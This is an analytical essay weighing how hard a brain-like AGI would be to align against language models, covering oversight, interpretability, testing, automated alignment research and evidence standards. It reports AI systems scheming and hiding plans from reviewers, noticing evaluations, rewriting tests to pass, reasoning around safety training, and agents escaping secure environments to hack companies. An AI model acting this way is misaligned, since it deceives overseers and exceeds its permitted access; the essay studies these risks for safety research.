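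Programmers would have to make a brain-like AGI want what a constitution describes, because understanding the document wouldn't give it that desire. In a December 2025 review of his research, Byrnes sketches a way to do this by intervening directly on the AGI's desires, so that it wants to obey people, follow the law, or invent a better solar cell.

A constitution can explain subtle ideas in ordinary language, but Byrnes doesn't know how to install such a complicated idea as a brain-like AGI's goal. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says he has ideas only for simpler targets, such as concrete concepts, things a programmer can check immediately, and people's feelings. He also worries about what would happen to an installed desire as the AGI learned. An AGI that wanted to follow the law would eventually face technologies that lawmakers hadn't anticipated, and it would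 have to decide what following the law meant in those cases without the motives that guide a human judge.

### Reading a system's thoughts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misconduct. METR and Redwood Research learned what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do partly by reading this kind of reasoning. The method works only if the model does much of its important reasoning in text and the text stays readable. Imitating human writing encourages this.

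A brain-like AGI would plan in its learned world model, which people couldn't read. It might talk to itself, as people do, but it would choose what to include in a written report, and an AGI that was scheming would leave those plans out.

Reviewers would also have far too many plans to read. Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second. Even two a second for 16 hours a day is about 42 million plans a year. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need roughly 350 years of full-time work. A useful AGI project would involve many such years of thought.

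Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, should carry over better than any other method here, because it needs access to the network but doesn't need the network to have imitated people. A brain-like design's separate value function and world model might make some of the work easier. But a brain-like AGI's concepts would keep changing, so researchers would have to keep updating their analysis, which they don't have to do for a frozen language model. A summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists continual learning, scale and competitive pressure among the reasons not to rely on interpretability alone.

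### Oversight by weaker AIs

Amplified oversight uses weaker, trusted AIs to supervise a stronger one that nobody yet trusts. Its proponents hope that people can supervise a system they don't fully understand if each AI checks one only slightly more capable than itself. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it among the topics Google DeepMind's safety teams work on.

Byrnes doubts that anyone would have a suitable supervisor for a brain-like AGI. In 2025 he thought language models were trustworthy enough for this role but not competent enough to make a huge difference. A weak brain-like AGI might be competent enough, but he doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy.

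He also expects supervising the stronger AGI to corrupt the supervisor. If the stronger AGI's goals change as it discovers new ideas and options, the supervisor will have to learn them too in order to judge what the AGI is doing. The supervisor's goals could then change as well.

Finally, Byrnes thinks spot checks make little sense for an AGI that keeps learning. If an AGI has spent six months planning a start-up and its supervisor examines its decision to turn down a large customer, the supervisor can't tell whether the decision was wise without knowing what the AGI learned about the market in those six months. Checking 0.1% of the decisions could therefore take nearly as much work as repeating the project.

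Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* gives the best reply. It imagines a supervisor, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Hugh could judge Arthur's decisions using powerful computers, many assistants, a lot of time, and hindsight, so he doesn't have to work alone or at Arthur's speed. Arthur could also supervise his own successor or advise Hugh on how to supervise better.

A well-resourced supervisor could follow the AGI's work on the start-up project from the first day, so the supervisor would already know the market when the decision came up. That would be expensive, but it might be worth it for an AGI that could do great harm. Language models are also much more capable than they were in 2025, which weakens Byrnes's claim that no competent supervisor exists, at least for a brain-like AGI of roughly human ability.

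Following the project closely would give the supervisor more opportunity to be corrupted, if Byrnes is right about that danger. But learning about misconduct doesn't always make someone want to take part in it. Most fraud investigators, for example, stay honest. Byrnes could answer that social drives keep them honest. A supervisor would need equally stable motives, and producing those is the problem that oversight was meant to help with.

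A long chain of supervisors is also more likely to let a mistake through. If each step independently has a 5% chance of passing on a serious flaw, the chance that ten steps pass on none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is doubtful about feedback from people at the start of such a chain. In his slides, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he compares asking people about a superintelligence's decisions to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have a preference between eating first and going to the park first, but not between countries it has never seen.

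Oversight could therefore help with early brain-like AGIs, especially if language models do the supervising. It is much less reliable as a way to reach superintelligence, because it needs at least one trustworthy supervisor at every level.

### Testing before release

Testing a language model before release relies on its weights staying fixed afterward. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so it would begin to differ from the tested version as soon as it was deployed.

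Developers could test how a brain-like AGI changes by training many copies and giving each a year of simulated work. If 500 copies all behaved well, the developers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of copies would misbehave under the same conditions. In his July notes, Byrnes assumes that brain-like AGI would need very little computing power to train, which would make it practical to run such a test and repeat it after every change to the reward function.

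The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. If every copy were waiting for a real chance to seize power, all 500 would pass. Such trials would be good at finding drift and clumsy misbehaviour, but they could not rule out patient scheming.

### Whether language models could help align a later design

AI agents can already find training methods that reduce some failures in language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

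1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far.
2. It described a new training method in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent shared the result with the others.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance the training had closed. For example, raising a test score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests, so a model that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored (0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. Agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving only on the easy tests. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly reduced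 the model's general ability.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate week-long run, agents reduced the ten failures together in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea for each failure. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150.

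Anthropic cautions that the study did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks. Work by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, cited in Conitzer's slides, gives some reason to doubt that they would. It found that harmless training in mathematics or coding could lead models to reason their way around their safety training. For example, one model reasoned that a request for ways to steal customers' credit card details might come from a security professional testing a shop's defences. A brain-like AGI would undergo RL for as long as it ran, so a fix that further RL could undo would be of little use.

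The agents' methods also start with a pretrained model, so they wouldn't transfer directly. But similar agents could work on reward functions. They could propose thousands, train a small planning agent on each, and look for cases where the planning agent earned reward without doing what its designers wanted.

Scoring the results would be much harder. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could measure, so the agents didn't need a person to decide whether a method had worked. Nobody has a test for whether a reward function would keep a superhuman planner kind. Success with small agents wouldn't be enough evidence, because Byrnes expects the worst failures to appear only when an agent becomes good at planning.

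Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if they weren't scheming, because so much of that research has no clear test of success. Byrnes makes a similar point about human experts in AGI alignment, who disagree so often that some of them must find faulty plans convincing. He thinks humans will have to solve most of the alignment problem before anyone builds a brain-like AGI, which could then help with narrower questions.

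Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental work, which AIs could do in large amounts to test and improve oversight methods. He points out that people can judge research by its content or by the process that produced it. They might therefore have some confidence in work they couldn't fully check if it came from a well-studied and trustworthy AI. He is unsure how far AI assistance can improve people's judgement of content, and doubts that it could easily help untrained online workers evaluate new string theory.

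Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described using language models to study how to align models smarter than people. However, general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will be good at this work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, underperforms on safety research tasks.

Language models seem better suited to finding flaws in reward functions than to certifying that one is safe. If a model finds that an agent can earn reward by drugging its owner, people can easily confirm the problem. If it finds no flaws after a million attempts, the reward function may be good, or the model may have missed something that a superintelligence would find. Ruling out flawed ideas would still be valuable, since the field has few promising ones.

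### Preparing for a brain-like AGI

Developers of language models can often wait for a failure, study it, and train it away. Byrnes wants researchers to work on a brain-like AGI's reward function and training environment before the system exists. They could write rough code for both and work out which parts can be tested in advance. In his July notes, he assumes that once one group builds a brain-like AGI, others would follow within a year or two, perhaps within months. That would leave little time to start this research from scratch.

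One possible design to study is the approval-directed agent, which does what its supervisor would approve of. In March 2026, Byrnes returned to this idea of Christiano's in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. He starts with the simpler problem of an agent that can edit the software that scores its plans. If the agent wants high scores, it will edit the software to get them. But if it uses its current scoring rule to judge the plan to edit the software, that plan will score poorly, because the edit does nothing to achieve its current goals.

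An approval-directed agent judges a plan by what its supervisor, Hugh, would think of it now. It would reject a plan to brainwash him, because the present Hugh would be appalled. An agent that instead wanted Hugh to approve of it eventually could brainwash him to get that approval.

Hugh couldn't examine millions of plans himself, so the agent would have to use a learned model of him, which could be wrong. Hugh might also have no opinion on a plan that involved physics he had never heard of. If the agent considered only plans Hugh understood, it might be safe but not very capable.

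Byrnes thinks human pride sometimes works like this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex was honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh's disapproval, and the plan becomes less attractive. Byrnes hopes a brain-like AGI could develop a similar pride in being honest and obedient.

A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it stopped matching what was good. This is a serious problem for an AGI that learns from reward, because it would feel proud more often if it imagined a Hugh who was easy to please. Its idea of Hugh could gradually become more lenient without any deliberate deception. Byrnes says the post contains no plan for alignment, but he thinks that if even a few people act on this kind of pride when nobody will find out, researchers can study how the brain makes it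 possible.

Containment would matter for either kind of AI, but a brain-like AGI would need it from early in training, when programmers are still learning what their reward function has taught it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Better containment would give programmers more time to find and correct mistakes, but it wouldn't improve the AGI's motives.

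Rules that depend on tracking large amounts of computing power would suit language models better than brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks that if a brain-like AGI needed far less computing power, tracking its training would be "an unprecedented challenge" for governments. Most groups he knows of that are working towards such systems are also strongly committed to publishing their ideas and code, so rules for a few large companies could miss many of the people able to build one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes measures that would be useful for any powerful system, whatever its design, such as assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for testing it.

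| Investment | If language models lead to AGI | If brain-like AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Better training text, constitutions and character training | Valuable while imitation shapes motives | Little use, except in hybrids |
| Keeping written reasoning readable | Valuable | Little use if the important thinking isn't in text |
| Reward function design | More valuable as developers use more RL | Essential |
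| Interpretability | Valuable | Valuable if it can keep up with learning |
| Tests for AIs that keep learning | Valuable once models learn on the job | Essential |
| Containment and secure testing | Valuable | Valuable, and needed earlier |
| Tracking computing power | Useful | Weak if training needs little of it |

Research on reward functions, interpretability, continual learning and containment would therefore help with both designs. Byrnes argues that safety researchers should prepare for several kinds of AGI because nobody knows which will arrive first, and that brain-like AGI gets far less attention than language models. Even someone who thinks brain-like AGI is unlikely could accept this argument, since a few more researchers can help a small field a lot.

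## How to judge the alignment difficulty of an AI design that does not exist yet

Nobody can test a brain-like AGI, so people estimate how hard it would be to align by reasoning from existing RL agents, humans, language models, and theory about how the design would work.

### What each kind of evidence has in common with the design

| Evidence | What it shares with brain-like AGI | What it lacks |
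|---|---|---|
| RL agents such as MuZero | Planning with a learned model, learning from a reward function | Knowledge of people, experience of the open world |
| Humans | The learning and planning methods, by definition | A reward function that somebody wrote |
| Language models | Knowledge of people and society | The training, since their behaviour starts from imitation |
| Theory | It is about the design itself | The details of an algorithm nobody has invented |

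Researchers have documented many cases of RL agents exploiting loopholes, such as an agent in a boat-racing game that spun in circles instead of finishing the race. They seldom write up agents that behave as intended, so the published cases are better evidence of how RL agents fail than of how often they do.

As evidence about brain-like AGI, eight billion humans are closer to a sample of one, because nearly all of them have the same evolved drives, whereas programmers could write almost any reward function. Observing many people teaches us a lot about the effects of those drives but little about the effects of other reward functions.

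*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* reports that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus orchestrate aggression, and others orchestrate parenting and sociable behaviour. Byrnes expects the same to be true of humans. If he is right, the same kind of learning system can serve friendly or hostile drives, so the reward function matters a great deal. But the rodent findings don't show how likely programmers are to write a friendly one.

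Language models provide the most evidence about brain-like AGI when an automatic checker rewards their results during training. Their good behavior in ordinary conversation is weaker evidence, because imitation could explain it.

Only theory deals with brain-like AGI directly, but it isn't independent of the other evidence. Byrnes's argument generalises from how RL and planning algorithms have behaved, so treating the spinning boat example and his argument as two separate reasons for worry partly counts the same evidence twice.

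### Who has to prove what

Byrnes wrote *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. The optimist points out that almost none of the minds anyone has met, human or language model, are ruthless sociopaths, and argues that Byrnes therefore can't call his strange belief the "default" and expect others to disprove it.

Byrnes answers that a shared label doesn't show that two things are alike. The word "AI" covers both language models and A*, a simple route-finding algorithm, just as "animal" covers both frogfish and humans. When the optimist objects that this leaves Byrnes with no evidence, Byrnes partly agrees, saying there is "no evidence either way, at least no evidence of that type".

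This reply works much better for dismissing evidence from language models than evidence from humans. A brain-like AGI would use the brain's methods, so humans must be more relevant to it than frogfish are to humans. To dismiss the evidence from humans, Byrnes needs his separate claim that inborn social drives make people kind, which is disputed.

The reply also weakens Byrnes's own case. Without evidence from language models and humans, he is left with theory and some game-playing programs, which are also unlike a brain-like AGI. MuZero, for example, has never been in a situation where it could betray someone. Byrnes could say that MuZero is still the better guide because an AI's motives depend more on how it learns than on what it knows. That may well be true, but it is part of the theory he is trying to support.

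The burden of proof depends on what someone wants to do. Anyone who claims that a brain-like AGI would be ruthless needs an argument for that claim, and anyone who wants to build one needs to argue that it wouldn't be. Preparing for the danger requires much less proof than either, just as people insure their houses against fires they think are very unlikely. Byrnes complains about people who won't prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen, which he calls "the insane bizarro-world reversal of Pascal's Wager". An optimist could therefore be right that Byrnes is overconfident and still have good reason to fund research on reward functions.

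### Whether uncertainty should pull estimates toward the middle

Byrnes is very confident. The podcast host Liron Shapira gives Byrnes's probability of doom as 90% in his notes to the interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. That figure depends on what companies and governments do as well as on how hard one design is to align. But it still raises the question of how sure anyone should be about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

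Byrnes's argument that brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default had six steps, and critics dispute five of them. Suppose each disputed step has probability s of being right, independently of the others, and that ruthlessness is certain if all five are right. If any step is wrong, ruthlessness has some other probability f. The overall probability is then

P = s⁵ + (1 − s⁵)f

| Chance that each step is right | P if f = 10% | P if f = 50% | P if f = 80% |
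|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 63% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 39% | 66% | 87% |

Doubts about the argument move the estimate toward f, which need not be close to 50%. An optimist who considers how rare sociopaths are might put f at 10%. A pessimist who thinks most reward functions leave out something important might put it at 80%. Even 50% isn't a neutral choice, because it depends on how the possibilities are divided. If each possibility is equally likely, kindness has a probability of one half when an AGI can be either kind or ruthless, but only a third when it can be kind, indifferent or cruel.

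The steps aren't independent. For example, a hybrid that learned to plan by imitating people would make several of them wrong at once. If the steps tend to be right or wrong together, the chance that all five are right is higher than s⁵. Even so, reaching 90% requires great confidence in every step, or a high f.

Byrnes is far less definite about when superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive. He expects it in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take less than 5 or more than 25.

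Byrnes could be right about the danger without knowing the date, just as an engineer can see that a bridge would collapse without knowing when anyone will build it. But the date could change what gets built, and his theory has to hold whether that happens early or late. A team that succeeded in three years would probably have used language models heavily, perhaps as parts of the system. A team that succeeded in 25 years might have had two decades of weaker brain-like agents to learn from.

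### How well anyone can judge language models

The alignment difficulty of language-model-based AI is also hard to judge, even though researchers can test language models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They relied much less on the models' alignment training or on Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight, used only Anthropic's own report, and weren't confident that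 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Limited ability becomes less reassuring as models improve, and it is getting harder to check. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

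Anthropic's report gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that these models received
- its tests of the finished models

Before building the first brain-like AGI, its developers would have no finished system to test and no earlier models of the same kind. They could still train small agents badly on purpose and examine the planned reward function, but even an argument that METR finds inadequate is stronger than any they could make in advance.

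Tests of finished models also have a weakness, because a model may notice that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, testers can normally be 95% confident that it would misbehave less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, and might have behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. With only 40 tests, testers can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave less than about 7% of the time in such situations. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so Mythos 5.2 may behave just as well unobserved,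 but testers can't tell from these results alone.

Records of real use are incomplete as well. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, the company went through the transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January.

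People also disagree about what such incidents mean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress a misconfiguration best explained the break-ins, and later walked the letter back. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but still treats the incidents as serious. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean the models learned in training to game the tests.

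Some of the uncertainty about language models also applies to brain-like AGI. If Byrnes overestimates how ruthless goal-directed search makes an agent, then both brain-like AGI and language models that get a lot of RL are safer than he thinks. Someone could therefore be fairly sure which design is harder to align without being sure how dangerous either one is.

### How earlier predictions turned out

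When Byrnes first published his series in early 2022, he hardly had to argue that AI would exploit the wording of its goals, because researchers had already seen it happen. Chatbots then made the worry seem outdated. Shapira attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the view that people should stop listening to the pessimists because they never imagined computers that talk to us without killing us.

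The pessimists' old prediction was mostly wrong about how the next impressive AI would treat instructions. But it has held up well as a claim about what happens when training optimizes hard for a score, including in language models that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. The pessimists' theory of RL was more accurate than their assumption that RL would produce the first AI people could talk to.

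This is awkward for both sides today. Optimists who generalise from chatbots expect the next kind of AI to resemble the leading kind, as the pessimists did before 2022. Byrnes relies on the part of the old theory that survived, but he also has to guess which design comes next. He told Shapira that "the jury's out" on what really powerful AI will be like.

Some forecasts about language models have done well. In May 2026, AISI predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. But that forecast covered only seven months and a kind of AI that AISI was already testing.

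Byrnes's record on language models is weaker. In 2025 he expected that ordinary debugging would soon stop models from lying and cheating, which was too optimistic. He also seems to have doubted their abilities too much. He told Shapira that Dario Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level AI research in 2027 was so unlikely that it didn't affect his plans, and AI agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These mistakes don't refute his theory of brain-like AGI, but they are reasons not to rely on his judgement alone.

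These cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and people tend to remember the striking ones. Still, nobody in these cases correctly predicted how a new kind of AI would behave before it existed.

### Experiments that researchers could run now

Small agents could test parts of the theory cheaply. Researchers could put a MuZero-like agent in a simulated office where it earns points for delivering coffee. Taking a colleague's cup is quicker than filling a new one, and the colleague is sometimes out of the room. They would train many copies under each of these conditions:

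1. The agent gets points for deliveries and no penalty for theft.
2. It also loses points when a colleague sees it take a cup.
3. It loses points whenever code that reads its world model detects that it expects to take somebody else's cup, whether or not anyone is watching.
4. It has the same rewards as in condition 2, but starts by imitating recordings of honest deliveries.

The main measurement would be the theft rate when the agent is alone minus the rate when somebody is watching. An agent that steals 60% of the time when alone and 2% of the time when watched has a gap of 58 percentage points.

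An agent might behave the same when alone as when watched only because it can't tell the difference. To check, the researchers could add a coin that appears only when the room is empty. If the agent looks for the coin only at those times, it can tell when it is alone.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With a penalty for being seen, agents steal mostly when alone, and the gap grows as they plan further ahead | Support for Byrnes's claim that behaviorist rewards teach concealment |
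| They stop stealing altogether, though they know when they are alone | Evidence against it, because punishing visible theft has produced a general reluctance to steal |
| The thought-reading penalty closes the gap, and it stays closed | A reward worth trying in larger agents |
| The gap closes and later reopens | The agents have learned to think about theft in ways the code doesn't detect |
| Agents that began by imitating stay honest through long RL | Hope for hybrids, and a problem for the claim that RL dilutes good habits |

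These agents would know almost nothing about people, so no single result would settle how a superhuman planner behaves. It would be more useful to see how the results change as researchers let the agents simulate 5, 50 or 500 moves before acting, and raise the chance of detection from 50% to 99%. If the gap shrank with better planning, that would be surprising if Byrnes is right.

A surprising result would also be stronger evidence than an expected one. Suppose Byrnes's theory gives a 95% chance that agents penalised only when seen stealing will steal in secret, and a rival theory gives 80%. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in each theory should raise their confidence in Byrnes's to only 54% if the agents steal in secret, but lower it to 20% if they don't.

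Supporters of each view should write down their predictions before anyone trains the agents. They could do the same for agents built on each new learning algorithm. After a few dozen rounds, they would have a record of how well each theory predicts the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet.
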